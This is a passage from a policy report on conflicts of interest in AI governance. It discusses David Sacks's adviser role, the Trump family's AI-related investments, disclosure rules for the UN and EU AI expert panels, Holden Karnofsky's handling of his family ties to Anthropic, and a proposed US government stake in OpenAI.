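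Sacks's compliance with the 130-day limit on his service was no easier to check than his finances. When the eight members of Congress wrote their letter on 17 September 2025, the administration had been in office for 167 business days. Sacks would have been well within the limit, at about 84 days, if he had worked on half of them, but would have passed it in July if he had worked on all of them. Craft said he was dividing his weeks to stay under the limit, but nobody had published how many days he had worked.

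Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. The group says that 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI. If so, a second member's opinion would do little to correct for bias in the first member's, because almost all of them have reason to be biased in the same direction.

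David Sacks remained influential after changing posts. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him in September 2026 as a top Trump adviser on AI. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of a political group that campaigns against AI regulation were senior executives at Craft, Sacks's firm. As private citizens, they are allowed to do this, but a report of Sacks's own finances would not have revealed their roles in the group.

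### The Trump family's AI investments

Trump's published trades are far more detailed than anything the public has seen from Sacks. In May 2026 the Office of Government Ethics released a list of 3,642 trades made in Trump's account in the first quarter of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that the trades totaled at least $220 million and averaged about 60 per trading day. The family had earlier said that a blind trust held its assets in funds that track the whole market.

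The Trump Organization told Axios that outside advisers choose the investments, and that neither the president nor his family directs them or hears about trades in advance. The large number of trades makes this believable. But even if the president had no part in buying shares in Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, he still gains if his policy on chip exports helps the company, and he can read in his own public report that he owns the shares.

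The White House has called the president's arrangement a blind trust, but his children manage it. An independent trustee would normally do so, according to Good Morning America. In a true blind trust, the trustee would also keep the holdings secret from the president, so he would have no list of trades to publish. A White House spokeswoman said, "There are no conflicts of interest."

On 20 September 2026 the Washington Post reported that the Trump family's businesses had become "increasingly intertwined" with the AI boom while Trump was resisting calls to slow the technology down. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Post's observation that Trump, unlike his recent predecessors, had not used a blind trust and was still buying and selling stocks. Eleven days later CREW, a watchdog group that campaigns on government ethics, reported in *As Trump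 promotes data centers, he holds millions in data center stock* that at the end of 2025 he owned millions of dollars of investments in companies that run or equip data centres.

In late November the New York Times reported on the Trump family's ties to Nvidia. Trump owned millions of dollars of Nvidia stock, a small part of his fortune, and his sons were officers of firms that had invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies. According to the extract in Political Wire's *Trump Family’s Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (2026), the family would therefore profit if Nvidia did well after Trump helped to arrange the return of its head, Jensen Huang.

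US financial disclosure reports cover an official's spouse and dependent children but not adult children, so outsiders have to piece together their interests. For example, Democracy Defenders Fund's *The Family Legacy* (2026) separately lists the president's Nvidia shares and the many companies that Donald Trump Jr.'s ventures have backed, such as the defence firm Anduril.

A list of shares can also omit larger interests. In May 2025 Sacks negotiated a deal that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 American AI chips. The Revolving Door Project says that, a few weeks earlier, the man who controls the Emirates' sovereign wealth fund had deposited $2 billion with World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. The timing doesn't prove that the money influenced the deal, but someone judging US chip policy would need to know who does business with the president's family as well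 as which stocks he owns.

Critics have made good use of the published trades, and most Americans were evidently aware of the conflict of interest. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter to Trump that cites individual rows of his trading report. Reuters found in the same month that 69 per cent of Americans, including half of Republicans, thought his business interests influenced his decisions, according to a summary by Senate Democrats.

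Trump kept trading anyway. The Journal quotes a remark he had made to the New York Times in January: "I found out that nobody cared." The poll suggests that people did care, or were at least suspicious, but they had little power to hold him accountable. He cannot run for president again, the law does not require him to step aside, and no ethics officer can make him sell.

The reports show that Trump has a financial interest in opposing a slowdown, but it is harder to tell whether, or how much, his investments have changed his decisions. He has other reasons to oppose a slowdown, including competition with China, and a few million dollars of Nvidia shares may matter little to someone so rich.

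### Expert panels at the United Nations and in the EU

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess how the technology is changing people's lives, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists 40 experts, some from the private sector. The panel is only advisory, but governments that can't afford their own AI scientists may depend on it heavily.

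The founding resolution did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes this to governments' failure to agree on anything more detailed. By contrast, a meeting of all member states decides the rules for the UN's scientific panels on climate change and biodiversity, including those on conflicts of interest.

The AI panel published a preliminary report in 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) responded that it left open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They argued that without an answer, outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the panel from the many interest groups that want to influence AI policy. They did not accuse any member of bias.

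The EU's AI Act bars the most obvious conflicts of interest on its scientific panel and uses disclosure for the rest. Under Article 68, panel members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Each expert must also make a public declaration of interests, and the European Commission's AI Office must have procedures to prevent conflicts and manage any that arise.

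The EU has more reason than the UN to be strict. Its panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, which may lead to an investigation of the company behind it. An expert with shares in a competitor could gain directly from such an alert. The UN panel has no comparable power over companies, and its private-sector members may know things that academics do not. It would still lose little by publishing full declarations, since its influence depends almost entirely on whether people trust it.

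Some of the panel's possible conflicts would not appear on a financial disclosure form. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that when the General Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest concerning an expert nominated by Russia. The concern was presumably loyalty to a government. Here too, the objection did not stop the appointments.

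One of the panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works to make AI safer. Such an organisation has some stake in how seriously people take AI's dangers. The UN states the role beside his name, so readers can take it into account, though many will see it mainly as a credential.

### An adviser who opened meetings with his conflict

Advisers without an official post may not have to file a disclosure form, and must decide for themselves what to disclose. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, began to explore what safety standards AI companies should meet. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and co-founder of Anthropic. She also owned shares in OpenAI, where she used to work.

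When an online forum reader asked Karnofsky how he would handle his conflict of interest, he replied that he regularly opened meetings by disclosing it if he wasn't sure the other person knew. He added that his wife had pledged to donate 80 per cent of her Anthropic shares, but that the pledge was not legally binding and did not cover her OpenAI shares. He wrote that he might only give advice, without any formal power, or might decide that he could not work on standards at all.

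This is much more than most advisers do. His listeners learned of the interest without having to search for it, and before they heard the advice. They could still have struggled to tell which way it might bias him, because Anthropic could benefit from weak standards that cost it little or from strict ones that it already met and its competitors did not.

But in the dice experiments, disclosure did the most harm when the adviser made it face to face, because people then followed bad advice more often. Someone who objected that one of Karnofsky's proposals would suit Anthropic might have seemed to accuse him of favouring his wife's company. Some of the people he met may also have hoped for grants from Open Philanthropy, which would have made disagreement even more awkward.

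Other differences make the comparison less worrying. The people in the experiments had to choose on the spot, while people who discuss safety standards can think it over and write a critical reply later. People in these discussions also know the subject and hear from many other advisers. A colleague could have reduced the awkwardness by disclosing the marriage before the meeting and collecting comments afterwards.

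Karnofsky also pointed out that much of the advice on standards would come from people who worked for AI companies, and that their conflicts were more direct than his. He did not think this was a reason to exclude them from the discussion. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument for giving any of them a vote on the final standards, and Karnofsky himself distinguished between advice and formal power.

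### When the government is the shareholder

A government can have a financial stake in AI companies even if none of its officials does. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company. The State of AI's *Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions* (2026), a critical commentary on the report, describes a plan for every leading American AI developer to contribute the same percentage to a public fund. The fund would be modelled on the one that pays Alaska's residents a share of the state's oil money, and OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion.

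Trump has called public ownership in AI companies "a beautiful thing". Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more of it and has proposed a one-off 50 per cent tax on AI companies' stock, which would also go into a public fund. In July, OpenAI's plan was still a proposal and would probably have needed an act of Congress. Anthropic, Google and Meta had not said they would take part. But the government already owned 10 per cent of a technology company, the chipmaker Intel.

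The government also decides when some AI models may go on sale. Shortly before the proposal became public, it delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and in June it made Anthropic switch off its newest models until the government was satisfied that they were secure. As a shareholder, it would lose money whenever such an order lowered the company's value.

If a delay cut OpenAI's value by 4 per cent, the government's 5 per cent stake would lose about $1.7 billion. The federal government spends that much in a few hours, so the loss should not matter much to the Treasury. It would matter more to the fund's managers, and perhaps to citizens expecting a dividend. The 5 per cent stake is worth about $125 for each American, which is probably too little to change anyone's view of AI safety. Half the company would be worth about $1,250 each, and Sanders's plan would also include shares in other companies.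 Voters are supposed to hold the regulator to account, but a larger fund would give them more to lose from strict regulation.

If a government fund owned shares in AI companies, everyone would know about the conflict of interest, so disclosing it would reveal nothing new. Recusal would not work either, because an official who stepped aside would hand the decision to another official of the same government. Congress could separate the fund's managers from the regulators and give the fund non-voting shares. That would limit the pressure on individual officials, but the government would still own the shares.

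The State of AI argues that the public can share in the profits of AI without this conflict, for example through a windfall tax or a fund that invests in the whole market. A tax would not remove the conflict entirely, because it would raise less if AI companies earned less. The US government already takes 21 per cent of companies' taxable profits, which gives it some interest in their growth. But a drop in tax revenue is hard to trace to one decision, whereas a share price can fall the afternoon a regulator announces a delay. A broad fund would dilute the loss. If it had 1 per cent of its money in OpenAI, the same 4 per cent fall would cost it 0.04 per cent of its value.
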